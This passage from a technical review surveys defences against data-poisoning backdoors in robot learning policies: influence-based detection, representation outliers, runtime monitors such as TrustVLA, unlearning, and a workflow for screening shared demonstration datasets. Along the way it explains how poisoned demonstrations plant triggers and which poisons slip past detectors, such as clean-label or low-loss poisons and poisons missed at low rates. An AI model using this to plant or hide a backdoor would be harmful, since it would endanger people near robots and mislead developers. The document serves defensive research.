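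Self-influence is best known as a way to find wrong labels. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that a mislabelled example scores high because the model learns its label mostly from that example, with little support from others. It recommends checking the highest-scoring examples first. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) uses the same idea as a benchmark, corrupting 10% of the labels in an image dataset and measuring how well self-influence ranks the corrupted examples.

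A single poisoned demonstration resembles a wrong label in this respect. In the earlier example of 49 clean demonstrations and one in which a sticker makes the robot overshoot the cup, the poisoned demonstration scores about 14.8 and each clean one scores about 0.0004. Nearly all of the 14.8 comes from $q$, the parameter for the sticker.

However, each poisoned demonstration is harder to detect when there are several. If ten of the fifty are poisoned, each scores only about 0.044, because the other nine already teach the policy the same response to the sticker. That is still about 100 times the score of a clean demonstration, but the clean demonstrations in this example are identical. Real ones vary, which could easily erase the gap. Scattered wrong labels don't all teach the same response, so a method's success at finding them is only weak evidence that it can find coordinated poison.

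The low-loss penalty also affects self-influence, and more severely than it affects an ordinary influence score, because the demonstration's gradient appears twice in the formula. In the second version of the example, the policy fits the poisoned demonstration almost perfectly, and one clean demonstration is clumsy. The clumsy one scores 3.84 and the poisoned one 0.0065, so a reviewer would look at the clean demonstration first.

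A possible remedy is leverage, a standard statistical measure of how strongly a model's output for an example depends on that example's own label, regardless of the model's error. Summed over the two steps of each demonstration, leverage is about 1.0 for the poisoned demonstration and 0.02 for each of the others, including the clumsy one. With ten poisoned demonstrations, it falls to 0.12 for each, much less sharply than self-influence does. Leverage would also be high for a useful demonstration of a rare situation, such as the only run with the cup at the table's edge.

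The approximations that make influence practical to compute can also remove this signal. For example, ATHENA's low-rank step would probably discard a direction that is present in only one poisoned demonstration.

When several poisoned demonstrations share a trigger, their influence on each other may be more informative than their influence on themselves. *A General Framework for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Influence Graph* (2021) calculates the influence of every training text on every other and looks for a group with strong mutual influence. In the example with ten poisoned demonstrations, the group stands out because each of the 45 pairs within it has a mutual influence of 0.044, compared with 0.0004 for every other pair.

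The framework also calculates influence on single words and keeps the largest value, so that a short trigger isn't lost in a long text. For robots, influence could be calculated on short segments of a demonstration for the same reason. But the method must be given the number of poisoned examples, which a developer would not know. The number of pairs also grows quickly, with 323 episodes making 52,003 pairs. Harmless demonstrations form groups too. In the Bookshelf task, the 20 vertical pulls against a white background might look like a poisoned group, but they were the demonstrations the robot most needed.

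### Influence on clean validation data

A score based on ordinary behaviour can find poisoned examples that change that behaviour. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, applied this approach to language models that summarise documents. Their poisoned training examples paired a document with a summary that reversed its sentiment, added toxic language, changed a fact or introduced a social bias. Without a trigger to limit the effect, the trained models misbehaved on normal documents, although standard measures of summary quality did not reveal it.

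Their defence estimates each training example's influence on 1,000 clean validation documents, ranks the examples by the absolute value of that influence, and passes the top 20% to a second filter. The absolute value matters because poisoned data can appear helpful, as in the sticker example when only one of the two steps is poisoned. Ranking by absolute influence would put the poisoned demonstration first in that case.

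But the most useful demonstrations also rank near the top, so the second filter is necessary. Thota and Nilizadeh check the candidates for mismatched sentiment, toxic language, factual errors and biased descriptions of social groups. These checks match the kinds of poison they had planted.

With 10% of the data poisoned, the top 20% contained 71% to 86% of the poisoned examples, depending on the model and the kind of poison. The 86% was for reversed sentiment in the BART model, so about 43% of the candidates there were poisoned before the second filter. Thota and Nilizadeh report 95% precision and 93% recall after filtering. This recall can't refer to all the poisoned examples, since 14% of them never reached the filter. If it refers only to those that did, the defence found about 80% of all the poisoned examples.

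Recall also depends on the poisoned examples having unusually strong influence. When Thota and Nilizadeh spread them evenly across high, medium and low influence, average recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%.

For robots, the approach is most promising against poisons that disturb normal operation, as GoBA did. It would not help in the original sticker example, where the poisoned and clean demonstrations get the same score. It also lacks a ready-made second filter, because no standard classifier recognises a malicious arm movement. In a small dataset, people could check the top-ranked demonstrations themselves. The top 20% of 323 episodes is 65 recordings, or about 16 minutes of video at 15 seconds each. A reviewer might still miss a clean-label poison.

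### Outliers in the model's representations

Another approach examines how the trained network represents each example instead of computing influence. These internal representations can reveal a change to the camera image, which the outlier scores in Bedi's audits could not detect because they used summaries of the robot's motion.

The best evidence comes from CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on about 2.3 million image–caption pairs from the web. Poisoning 0.01% of the pairs was enough to create a backdoor that worked every time.

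The poisoned images all contained the same trigger, so the network placed them close together and far from everything else. To detect this, Huang and colleagues draw a random batch of 2,048 examples and measure the distance from each image to its 16th-nearest neighbour. When poison is rare, a poisoned image has few or no other poisoned images in its batch, so its neighbours are clean and distant. A refinement compares this distance with the same distance for each neighbour:

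$$\text{SLOF}_k(x)=\frac1k\sum_{o\in \text{NN}_k(x)}\frac{d_k(x)}{d_k(o)}$$

Here $d_k(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and $\text{NN}_k(x)$ is the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours. A value well above 1 means $x$ is in a much emptier region than its neighbours.

With a ResNet-50 image encoder, the plain distance had an AUROC of at least 0.967 for all ten attacks. The search took about 15 minutes on four GPUs, not counting the time to train the model. Huang and colleagues then removed the most suspicious 10% of the data, using a related outlier score, and trained new models. The attack success rate fell below 1% for seven of the nine attacks in this test, and to 9.6% and 15.0% for the other two. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

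Removing 10% of the data is imprecise when at most 0.1% is poisoned, because at least 99 of every 100 discarded examples are clean. The web dataset could lose this much data without much harm because many of its outliers were useless anyway, such as placeholder images for pictures that were no longer available. A set of 323 robot demonstrations probably contains less data that can be safely discarded.

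Clean-label poisons were harder to find. Their captions are genuine and varied, so they have less in common than poisoned pairs with a standard false caption. The AUROC of the plain distance was 0.97 with ResNet-50 but only 0.69 with a vision transformer, the type of image encoder that most VLAs use. The clean-label backdoor worked only 19% of the time in the transformer, but that doesn't explain the weak signal by itself, because another backdoor worked only 12% of the time there and the same score detected its examples with an AUROC of 0.98. Huang and colleagues suggest that developers use ResNet-50 to clean the data and then train whichever encoder they want.

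The method can also fail when poison is common. At a poisoning rate of 10%, a batch contains about 205 poisoned images, so the 16 nearest neighbours of a poisoned image can all be poisoned. SLOF's AUROC fell to 0.63, but returned to almost 1.00 when Huang and colleagues used 256 neighbours, more than the number of poisoned images in the batch. The number of poisoned neighbours doesn't fully explain the drop, because SLOF still had an AUROC of 0.999 at a poisoning rate of 5%, when a batch contains about 100 poisoned images.

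Robot video would make crowding worse because many frames in a recording are nearly identical, so a poisoned frame would have close neighbours in its own recording. Comparing each frame only with frames from other recordings would avoid this, but it would not prevent false alarms when a contributor has an unusual kitchen or camera, since that contributor's harmless frames would also be far from everything else.

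Huang and colleagues also found a backdoor that nobody appears to have planted. The dataset contained 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake with the same caption. They reconstructed a trigger from these pictures and added it to other images. Their own model then gave the cake caption 92% of the time, and a publicly released model 99%. Robot datasets may contain similar accidental backdoors, for example if one laboratory's distinctive table mat appears only in demonstrations of a single task.

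### Starting from a few confirmed poisons

The search is easier once someone has found a poisoned example. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an expert has verified a handful of training images, some clean and some poisoned, and looks for others like them. Its standard set for CIFAR-10 has 22 images: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned images.

So few examples are not enough to train a classifier. SAGE instead trains a network on a separate image dataset to place images of the same kind close together, then uses it unchanged to compare each remaining image with the verified ones. The score of image $i$ is

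$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_{j\in G}e^{\lambda s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_{j\in G}e^{\lambda s_{ij}}}$$

where $G$ is the verified set, $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between two images, and $g_j$ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one. The scale $\lambda$, which the network learns in training, determines how strongly the closest matches dominate. SAGE removes an image if its score is at least 0.5. For instance, if $\lambda$ is 10 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 with the two poisons and 0.5 with the 20 clean images, its score is 0.85. The two close matches outweigh the 20 weaker ones.

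Han and colleagues first tested SAGE on attacks without a trigger, which aim to make the model misclassify one particular image. In every CIFAR-10 setting, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average, and it also removed about 270 to 510 clean ones. The attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. On a dataset with 200 classes, SAGE found only about half of the poisoned images.

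Clean-label backdoors were harder to remove. SAGE reduced the success rate of one from 91% to 13%, but three others still worked 27% to 46% of the time. A competing defence stopped those three more effectively but reduced the model's accuracy on clean images to between 46% and 55%.

The choice of clean examples mattered more than their number. When Han and colleagues picked them at random instead of taking equal numbers from each class, they mistakenly removed between 1,500 and 2,200 clean images, up from about 200. A robot dataset has no such classes, but tasks and phases of movement could play the same role. For the cup task, the verified clean examples should include reaching, grasping, carrying and releasing. Otherwise, SAGE might flag every release because the nearest verified example is a poisoned one.

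The bigger difficulty is finding the confirmed poisons that SAGE needs to start from. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned images with altered features and correct labels. A developer who has traced one misbehaviour to a poisoned demonstration could use SAGE to look for the rest. This would help most when there are many poisons to find. Bühler and Schutera's dataset has only three, so starting from two would leave one to find.

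### Testing whether trusted data explains an output

A developer with trusted examples but no known poisoned ones can test whether the model's response to a new input depends on the same parameters as its normal responses. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to a trained model's parameters, keeping the loss on clean data low, and record how the loss on each input changes. If the losses on the new input and the trusted examples rise and fall together, the model probably processes them in the same way, while a low correlation is a reason to suspect the new input.

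DAUNCE similarly compares losses across copies of a model to find influential training data. Keenan and colleagues instead compare new inputs with trusted ones and, like Hammoudeh and Lowd, use the model's own prediction as the label.

The reason this works is that a hidden backdoor should depend mainly on parameters that barely affect ordinary behaviour. In the sticker example, random changes that respect the loss move $q$ much further than $p$. With the cup on the right, the arm moves by $p$ without the sticker and by $p+q$ with it. If the random changes have variances in proportion to the inverse Hessian, the correlation between these two movements is

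$$\sqrt{\frac{1/1.01}{1/1.01+1/0.03}}\approx 0.17$$

Two clean runs with the cup on the right have a similarity of 1. *Quality over Quantity* (QoQ), which compares gradients without correcting for curvature, gave the corresponding poisoned step a similarity of 0.71. In this example, the inverse Hessian therefore makes the poison much easier to distinguish.

Keenan and colleagues checked the geometry on an image classifier small enough for them to calculate the full Hessian. The 208 most sharply curved directions contained 90% of the squared gradient for clean images, but it took 1,605 directions to reach 90% for images with the trigger.

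Keenan and colleagues tested defences on 25 combinations of attack and image dataset, rating each on a scale where 1 means the defence stops the attack completely without reducing accuracy and 0.5 means it has no effect. With 5% of the data poisoned, their method averaged 0.93 and the best competing defence 0.83. With 0.1% poisoned, the averages were only 0.63 and 0.59, perhaps partly because a weaker backdoor leaves less for a defence to prevent. The ratings are somewhat optimistic because they chose the best cut-off for each detector that examines inputs, including their own, after seeing the results.

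The language-model results are stronger. One backdoor had no fixed trigger word and activated whenever a user's biography described a software engineer. Keenan and colleagues detected it with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.76 for the best method based on internal representations. On a model trained to make its internal representations look normal, their method reached 1.00 and the best alternative reached 0.91. These results are a good reason not to rely on representation outliers alone.

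The method took about 12 seconds per input with a two-billion-parameter language model. At that speed, analysing a 450-step rollout would take 90 minutes, so the method could help to review a recording but would be too slow to stop a moving arm.

Keenan and colleagues did not use the method to search training data. In principle, a developer could use it to compare every demonstration with a few trusted ones, then review the demonstrations with the lowest correlations. This would resemble QoQ with a correction for curvature, and it would have a similar weakness, because a useful demonstration of something the trusted set omits would also get a low score.

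### Monitoring a running robot

A monitor can also check for the trigger while the robot works. In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found two signs of the trigger in VLAs with backdoors. When the trigger was in view, the model's uncertainty, which normally varies across the camera image, became almost uniform, and later layers attended more to the area around the trigger.

TrustVLA combines several measures of uncertainty into one score and sets the alarm threshold from clean rollouts. After an alarm, it searches for a small region, at most about 6% of the image, that might be responsible. It uses attention to pick candidate regions, but accepts one only if masking it brings the score back to normal. It then fills in the region to match its surroundings and lets the policy act on the repaired image. If no region passes, it switches to a fail-safe mode.

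Fu and colleagues tested TrustVLA on OpenVLA in the LIBERO simulator, with two backdoor attacks. It raised no false alarms in 4,000 clean rollouts and missed 11 of 4,000 triggered ones. It also raised the success rate of triggered policies from zero to between 84% and 98%, depending on the attack and the group of tasks.

They then ran a poisoned π0.5 policy on a real arm, with a purple block as the trigger and 30 rollouts for each condition:

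| Task | No trigger | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, with TrustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting strawberries in a bowl | 17 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Stacking blocks | 28 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

These are good results, but in both attacks the attacker interferes with the model itself or the way it is fine-tuned, which a contributor to a shared dataset cannot do. A backdoor that a policy learns in ordinary training from a few poisoned demonstrations may not leave the same signs. TrustVLA is also designed for small visual triggers, so it would not suit Bühler and Schutera's trigger word. Fu and colleagues make no claim about triggers that are inseparable from the objects of the task, or about attackers who adapt to the defence.

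An alarm gives someone cleaning a dataset an attribution query. The flagged recording contains the trigger, and TrustVLA has already produced a version of the image without it. A developer could run the policy on both versions and trace the difference between the two actions to training demonstrations, without staging the scene again and removing objects one by one. Fu and colleagues did not try this, and it would reveal a backdoor only after the trigger had appeared in front of the robot.

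### Trusted data, poisoning rates and classes

Standard tests of backdoor defences are a poor guide to how they would perform on robot data. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers and found that more than 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of tiny images. Few papers considered clean-label attacks, and fewer than 5% of the defences operated only before training, when a developer would want to screen a dataset. Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments and found that a defence's effectiveness varied substantially with the set-up.

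Research in this area typically assumes that some trusted data is available, according to Abad and colleagues. A robot laboratory can collect it fairly quickly, since ten demonstrations of one task take a few minutes to record, and QoQ's developers used a trusted set of that size. Some methods need more data. Keenan and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.99 with 50 trusted images for comparison, but they used another 2,500 clean images to guide the random changes to the parameters. A laboratory's own recordings also share its camera, lighting and operators, so harmless demonstrations from elsewhere may look suspicious beside them.

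If the trusted data came from the same public source as the rest, it might be poisoned too. Keenan and colleagues tested this by adding images with the trigger to their trusted set. When these images made up 5% of the set, the AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 for the simple average of correlations and from 1.00 to 0.88 for a version that uses image classes. By contrast, Han and colleagues cite research in which five other defences broke down when less than 1% of their supposedly clean data was poisoned.

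Searching by self-influence or representation outliers works best when few demonstrations are poisoned, as in the robot attacks described earlier, although a low poisoning rate also lowers precision.

Discrete classes make it easier to search for poisoned examples in image classification. SAGE needs them to choose balanced clean examples, and the framework based on mutual influence measures the probability of a label. Robot actions are continuous, so a slightly different grasp isn't a different class. Searching for representation outliers and the simple version of functional attribution don't require classes, which makes them easier to adapt to robot demonstrations.

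Finally, a contributor may have a reason to distort the scores. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* that one participant in a shared training project can make its data look considerably more valuable without reducing the model's accuracy. A high attribution score is therefore not evidence that a contributor is honest.

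## From a flagged demonstration to a repaired policy

Once a developer has scored a shared dataset, someone has to decide which demonstrations to remove, and even a good detector may flag mostly harmless ones. A realistic example is the LeRobot community dataset, which Bühler and Schutera report contains 481 smaller datasets, with about 22,900 episodes and 10.6 million frames. They calculate that an attacker would need to contribute about 230 poisoned episodes to reach the 1% share that disabled their own robot.

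Suppose that 1% of the episodes are poisoned, and that a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the clean ones:

| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 206 | 1,134 | 1,340 |
| Not flagged | 23 | 21,537 | 21,560 |
| Total | 229 | 22,671 | 22,900 |

Only about 15% of the flagged episodes are poisoned. If $q$ is the poisoned share of the dataset, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

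$$\text{precision}=\frac{q\,r}{q\,r+(1-q)\,f}$$

For half the flagged episodes to be poisoned, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.9%.

Flagging can still help if people review the flagged episodes. At about 15 seconds per episode, they would watch less than six hours of video instead of 98.

The 23 missed episodes are more worrying. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that the success of an attack on a language model depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. Bühler and Schutera leave open whether this holds for robots. If it does, 23 episodes could be enough, and an attacker would not need 230. With three poisoned episodes in the dataset, the same detector would flag about 1,150 episodes to find two or three of them. If its misses are independent, it would have a 27% chance of missing at least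 one.

### Choosing a cut-off

Developers rarely know how much of a dataset is poisoned, so it is hard to decide how much to remove. *TraceGuard* (2026) presents a filter for image–text data that chooses the amount automatically. The filter removed 20.07% of the data and found all the poison when one attack had poisoned 20%, but it removed 10% and found none of the poison when the same attack had poisoned less than 5%. Most of the robot attacks described earlier also poison less than 5% of the data.

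*TraceGuard* also compares the filter with a cut-off set at the true poisoned share. When a different attack poisoned 20% of the data, the filter found only 3.4% of the poison and the backdoor still worked 90% of the time. The informed cut-off reduced the backdoor's success rate to 0.01%. But it did worse than the filter in a test with half the data poisoned. Both methods removed half the data, and the filter found 92% of the poison while the cut-off found 51%.

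A fixed threshold on the training loss has a similar problem. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), a paper on removing backdoors, reports that most examples with a very low loss after training are poisoned, but that some clean ones have an equally low loss.

A developer with trusted demonstrations can instead set the false-alarm rate. A rule that flags every episode that looks more suspicious than all $n$ trusted ones will flag a clean episode with probability $1/(n+1)$, which is 9% for ten trusted demonstrations and 1% for 99. This assumes that the trusted and shared demonstrations come from the same kind of source, which is doubtful for recordings from hundreds of homes and laboratories.

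A detector's cut-off can fail on unfamiliar tasks even when its ranking of rollouts stays accurate. *TMT* tests STRIP, a detector adapted from image classification, against the GoBA attack. With clean rollouts of every task available to its developers, STRIP had an AUROC of 0.95 and caught 80% of triggered rollouts. When they had clean rollouts of only three tasks, its AUROC on the other seven was still 0.94, but it caught only 4% of triggered rollouts.

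The harm from false alarms also depends on which clean episodes they affect. Losing 1,134 of 22,900 episodes at random would probably do little harm, but detectors tend to flag unusual ones. Those 1,134 episodes equal 24 average-sized datasets and might include the only recordings of some tasks or kitchens. *MolmoAct2* (2026), a paper on robot policies trained partly on community data, presents the variety of backgrounds, objects and set-ups as the reason that data is valuable. Automatic deletion therefore needs a stricter cut-off than human review, which is limited in practice by the reviewers' time.

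### Scoring contributors as well as episodes

A shared dataset often contains many episodes from each contributor. A newer community collection on Hugging Face has 50,622 episodes from 235 contributors, an average of about 215 each. Combining the scores of one contributor's episodes could reveal a pattern too weak to see in any single episode.

With the detector from the example, an honest contributor of 100 episodes would have about five flagged, and rarely more than ten. If half of a contributor's episodes were poisoned, about 48 would be flagged. If only three were poisoned, between seven and eight would be flagged on average, and an honest contributor could easily have that many by chance. Contributor scores would therefore quickly expose someone who uploads mostly poison, but could miss a few poisoned episodes among good ones. They would also be especially unfair to an honest contributor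 with an unusual camera.

*MolmoAct2* describes filtering whole datasets. It collects 38,059 episodes from 1,222 public datasets by 377 users. The last of four filtering stages automatically assigns a reward score to three sampled episodes from each dataset, and keeps the dataset if their average is above that of datasets that people had audited. Sampling so few episodes is a sensible way to save effort when the aim is quality, but three episodes drawn at random from Bühler and Schutera's 323 would include a poisoned one only about 3% of the time.

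Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, tested ways to trace a robot's behavior to the people who taught it, using simulated robots that learn from several users' corrections. They measured each user's true influence by rerunning the robot's whole history without that user, then tried to estimate that influence from the training log. When one of three users was clearly harmful, repeating the logged training without each user in turn identified the harmful user in 85% to 95% of runs.

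Six users with random preferences were much harder to rank. The estimates had a correlation of only 0.25 to 0.32 with the true ranking, no better than ranking users by their number of corrections. A quick gradient-based estimate in the style of TracIn did worse, at 0.11 to 0.18. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because the true ranking relied on a single rerun per user. None of these users planted a backdoor, so the experiment is evidence only about finding visibly harmful contributors.

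### Retraining without the flagged episodes

The most dependable way to remove a demonstration's effect is to retrain the policy without it. A laboratory with enough compute for influence scores can usually do this too, since Agia and colleagues estimated that scoring a dataset with CUPID takes about as much compute as training the policy.

Retraining can't remove the effect of poison that nobody found. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) manipulated 1% of the training images for several classifiers, then retrained the classifiers without some of those images. Leaving out even 80% of them did not remove the harm. On CIFAR-10, that would have left about 100 manipulated images. In the Qwen3 experiment, removing 84% of the poison was enough, so the amount that can safely remain varies.

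One editing method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, did better than retraining in part of the study by Goel and colleagues. It weakens the parameters that matter most to the flagged examples, and it removed a backdoor when only 10% of the poisoned images were known. But it also lowered accuracy on ordinary images, and it failed completely when the manipulation was swapped labels.

Retraining also has to follow the original procedure. The users in Pathak and Krishna's simulations took turns correcting the robot, which trained after each session. When Pathak and Krishna pooled the remaining corrections and retrained once, the policy was 1.3 times as far from the correct one as training noise would explain. When they instead repeated the remaining sessions in their original order, the distance fell within the range that noise would explain.

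A robot can also keep a bad habit if copies of the bad data remain in storage. In another test, a harmful user had taught the robot to prefer a particular route, and it took that route 66 percentage points more often than it should have. After eight more rounds of training with other users, the excess was still 10 points, because the harmful user's corrections remained in the stored training data. Deleting them reduced the excess to 1 point.

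Some influence remains even after careful deletion. When users only nudged the robot, each recorded action combined the robot's movement with the person's, so other people's recordings already contained the removed user's habits. No method recovered the correct policy when the nudging was of intermediate strength. The same could happen if operators recorded new demonstrations with assistance from a poisoned policy.

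Few laboratories train a VLA from scratch. Most start from a pretrained model, and its pretraining data may also contain harmful demonstrations. *SmolVLA* (2025), for example, pretrains its model on community datasets that it describes as varied and noisy. A laboratory that starts from such a model can repeat its own fine-tuning without the flagged episodes, but this does not remove the effects of any poisoned pretraining data.

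### Editing the trained policy

Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of particular training examples by editing the trained model, which takes much less compute than retraining. The most thorough test on robots comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*. They collected 130 demonstrations of a real arm carrying a cup, 30 of which taught it to release the cup at the wrong point and knock things over. They trained one policy on all 130 and another on the 100 good ones, then tried three ways of editing the faulty policy:

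- Redirect finds the moments when the bad demonstrations depart from the good ones, and trains the policy towards the good actions there.
- Gradient ascent trains the policy to fit the bad demonstrations worse.
- Fine-tuning simply continues training on the good demonstrations.

Li and colleagues judge each edit on two axes, both measured against retraining. The behaviour axis compares the actions of the edited and retrained policies in the same recorded situations. Policies retrained with different random seeds also differ from one another, so the target is that difference rather than zero. Around the point where the bad demonstrations went wrong, retrained policies differed from one another by 1.81 units on average, the unedited policy differed from a retrained one by 3.99, and the redirected policy by 3.45. Redirect therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between 3.99 and 1.81.

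The evidence axis measures whether an auditor can tell that the policy was trained on the removed demonstrations. A membership test compares the policy's loss on them with its loss on similar demonstrations that weren't used in training. For retrained policies, the test had an AUROC of 0.639 instead of the expected 0.5, because the groups contained only 30 and 10 demonstrations. The test only ranks losses, so it can't show that an edit has gone too far. The audit therefore also compares the policy's loss with that of retrained policies.

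The results for ACT, a small single-task policy, were:

| Policy | Behaviour gap closed | Membership AUROC | Loss on removed demonstrations (retrained = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0% | 1.000 | 0.22 |
| Fine-tuned | 3% | 1.000 | 0.19 |
| Redirected | 25% | 1.000 | 0.40 |
| Gradient ascent, 200 steps | −58% | 0.650 | 0.84 |
| Gradient ascent, 400 steps | −182% | 0.533 | 1.83 |

On the robot, the redirected policy succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, compared with 20 for the retrained policy, 9 after fine-tuning, 7 after gradient ascent and 5 for the unedited policy. But the membership test identified the removed demonstrations as easily after the redirect as before it. The test averages over whole recordings, and only 8.6% of the time steps in those demonstrations belonged to the part that the redirect targets. In that part, the policy's loss rose to about the level of a retrained policy.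 In the other parts, it rose to only between 20% and 68% of that level.

Gradient ascent had almost the opposite effect. It could bring the membership ranking down to the level of retraining, but it moved the policy's actions further from those of a retrained policy. After 400 steps, the policy fitted the removed demonstrations much worse than a policy that had never seen them. The drop in membership ranking was also unreliable. When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other starting policies, the membership test still detected the removed demonstrations after 400 steps.

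To combine the measurements, Li and colleagues trained 19 policies on the good demonstrations alone and measured how unusual each one was compared with the others. They then did the same for every edited policy. The conformal test turns this into a p-value:

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of retrained policies at least as unusual}}{19+1}$$

If an edited policy is more unusual than all 19 retrained policies, $p$ is 1/20, or 0.05, the lowest value the test can give. Every edited policy got this result, with scores from 16 to 57, while no retrained policy scored above 3.4. The test can show that an edit differs from retraining, but a pass would not prove that nothing remains. The test is useful for studying editing methods, but it requires 19 rounds of retraining, which would defeat the purpose of editing a policy to save compute.

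Results were similar on the larger π0.5. The policy succeeded in 17 of 20 trials after redirect and 18 after fine-tuning, up from 2 before editing, but the membership AUROC stayed at 1.000 for both methods. In a simulated comparison of 14 methods, only redirect recovered any of the lost success, between 12% and 33% of it. Another method almost matched retraining on the membership test but left a policy that no longer worked. Redirect can be used only if the bad demonstrations pass through situations for which good actions are known.

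Goel and colleagues point out that a developer who wants to remove poison does not need to satisfy a privacy auditor. A membership test, which checks whether a model was trained on particular examples, therefore can't prove either that a harmful behaviour survives or that it is gone. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) gave eight unlearning methods the complete list of poisoned examples for image and language models, and none could undo every kind of attack. They conclude that these methods currently offer limited benefit over retraining.

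The robot experiment also relies on someone having already identified the 30 bad demonstrations. Li and colleagues tested identification separately, using RoboMimic simulations in which 60 of 240 demonstrations contained an artificial fault. A loss-based score ranked those 60 as the most suspicious. When the bad demonstrations were instead recordings by less skilled operators, precision among the top 60 was only 43%. Stopping at 60 requires knowing how many demonstrations are bad, and Li and colleagues do not explain whether the score also used known clean examples. The search was also much easier than finding three poisoned episodes among 320, because a quarter of the data was faulty and there was no trigger.

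### Testing for a backdoor after the repair

The faulty release point caused failures in ordinary trials, so the rise from 5 successes to 18 was evidence that the repair worked. Success rates in ordinary trials don't reveal a backdoor in the same way. Bühler and Schutera's robot succeeded about half the time with or without poison in its training data, so a 50% success rate after a repair would not show whether the backdoor had been removed.

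If the developers know the trigger, they can run the repaired policy with and without it from the same starting positions. *When Attention Betrays* (2026), which tests a backdoor defence on a real two-armed robot, separately reports success in clean trials, how often the trigger still causes the attacker's action, and success at the original task when the trigger is present. The last result matters because a robot can stop performing the attacker's action and still fail at its original task. Averaging clean success with the rate at which the backdoor fails can mislead, because a policy with 90% clean success and a backdoor that works 40% of the time gets the same score as one with 60% and 10%.

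A fair comparison also needs an unpoisoned policy, because an unfamiliar word can lower the success rate by itself. In Bühler and Schutera's set-up, a repaired policy should be expected to succeed only about 28% of the time with the trigger word present, not 50%. Even if the trigger causes no misbehaviour in 20 trials, the true rate of misbehaviour could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 trials with no misbehaviour.

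The retest should vary the trigger, since Bühler and Schutera's trigger word also worked in the middle and at the end of an instruction, although every poisoned episode had it at the front. The trigger may also be something a camera can't see. In *State Backdoor* (2026), it is the arm's starting position, which a test that only adds objects and phrases would miss. Pruning and fine-tuning the policy did not remove that backdoor.

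If the trigger is known, the policy can also be repaired without finding the poisoned demonstrations. In *TMT*, a frozen copy of the poisoned policy supplies the actions it would take without the trigger, and a second copy learns to take those actions whether or not the trigger is present. In simulation, task success with the trigger in view rose from almost zero to between 92% and 96%, and success without the trigger changed by no more than 2.2 percentage points. The repair could leave a second backdoor with a different trigger intact.

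If the trigger is unknown, the removed recordings are the best place to look, because they contain it even if no reviewer can recognise it. Developers could feed the recorded images and instructions to the repaired policy and check whether it still predicts the recorded wrong actions, much as Li and colleagues compare actions on their behaviour axis. Passing this test would not prove that the repair worked, because the policy that Bühler and Schutera trained with one poisoned episode predicted nearly normal movements but still failed on the robot. The test would also not cover any trigger that appears only in episodes the detector missed.

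Developers need to repeat these tests after every removal. Di, Douglas and colleagues warn in *Hidden Poison* that deleting data can activate a poison that had no visible effect before.

### A workable order of steps

1. Record who contributed each episode, and log the order and random seeds of every training run. Pathak and Krishna rebuilt policies from such a log, but only small simulated ones. The log also preserves data that a contributor may want deleted.
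2. Score every episode with a method that does not need the trigger, such as a search for representation outliers, and compare contributors as well. These methods have found poison in image and text datasets. Their accuracy on robot demonstrations with a trigger is unknown.
3. Give people as many of the top-ranked episodes as they have time to review, and check everything else from a contributor once a reviewer confirms a poisoned episode. Review avoids most of the cost of false alarms, though a clean-label poison can look normal even to a careful viewer.
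4. Retrain without the confirmed episodes, starting from a base model that never saw them if one exists. The retrained policy did best in Li and colleagues' ACT trials, but the image experiments by Goel and colleagues show that retraining can fail when a fifth of the poison remains.
5. Test the new policy in ordinary scenes, with every suspected trigger, and on the removed recordings. Real-robot studies have measured triggered behaviour in this way, but no test covers a trigger that nobody suspects.
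6. Monitor the robot in use and trace any alarm back to the training data. The monitors in TrustVLA and *TMT* have detected triggers on real arms. Nobody has yet used such an alarm to find the demonstrations responsible.

*Delta-Influence* (2024) comes closest to joining these steps. Starting from as little as one affected test image, it traced the poisoned training images, retrained the model without them and removed several kinds of attack. It used image models, and as of December 2026 no published study appears to have tested the whole sequence on a robot.
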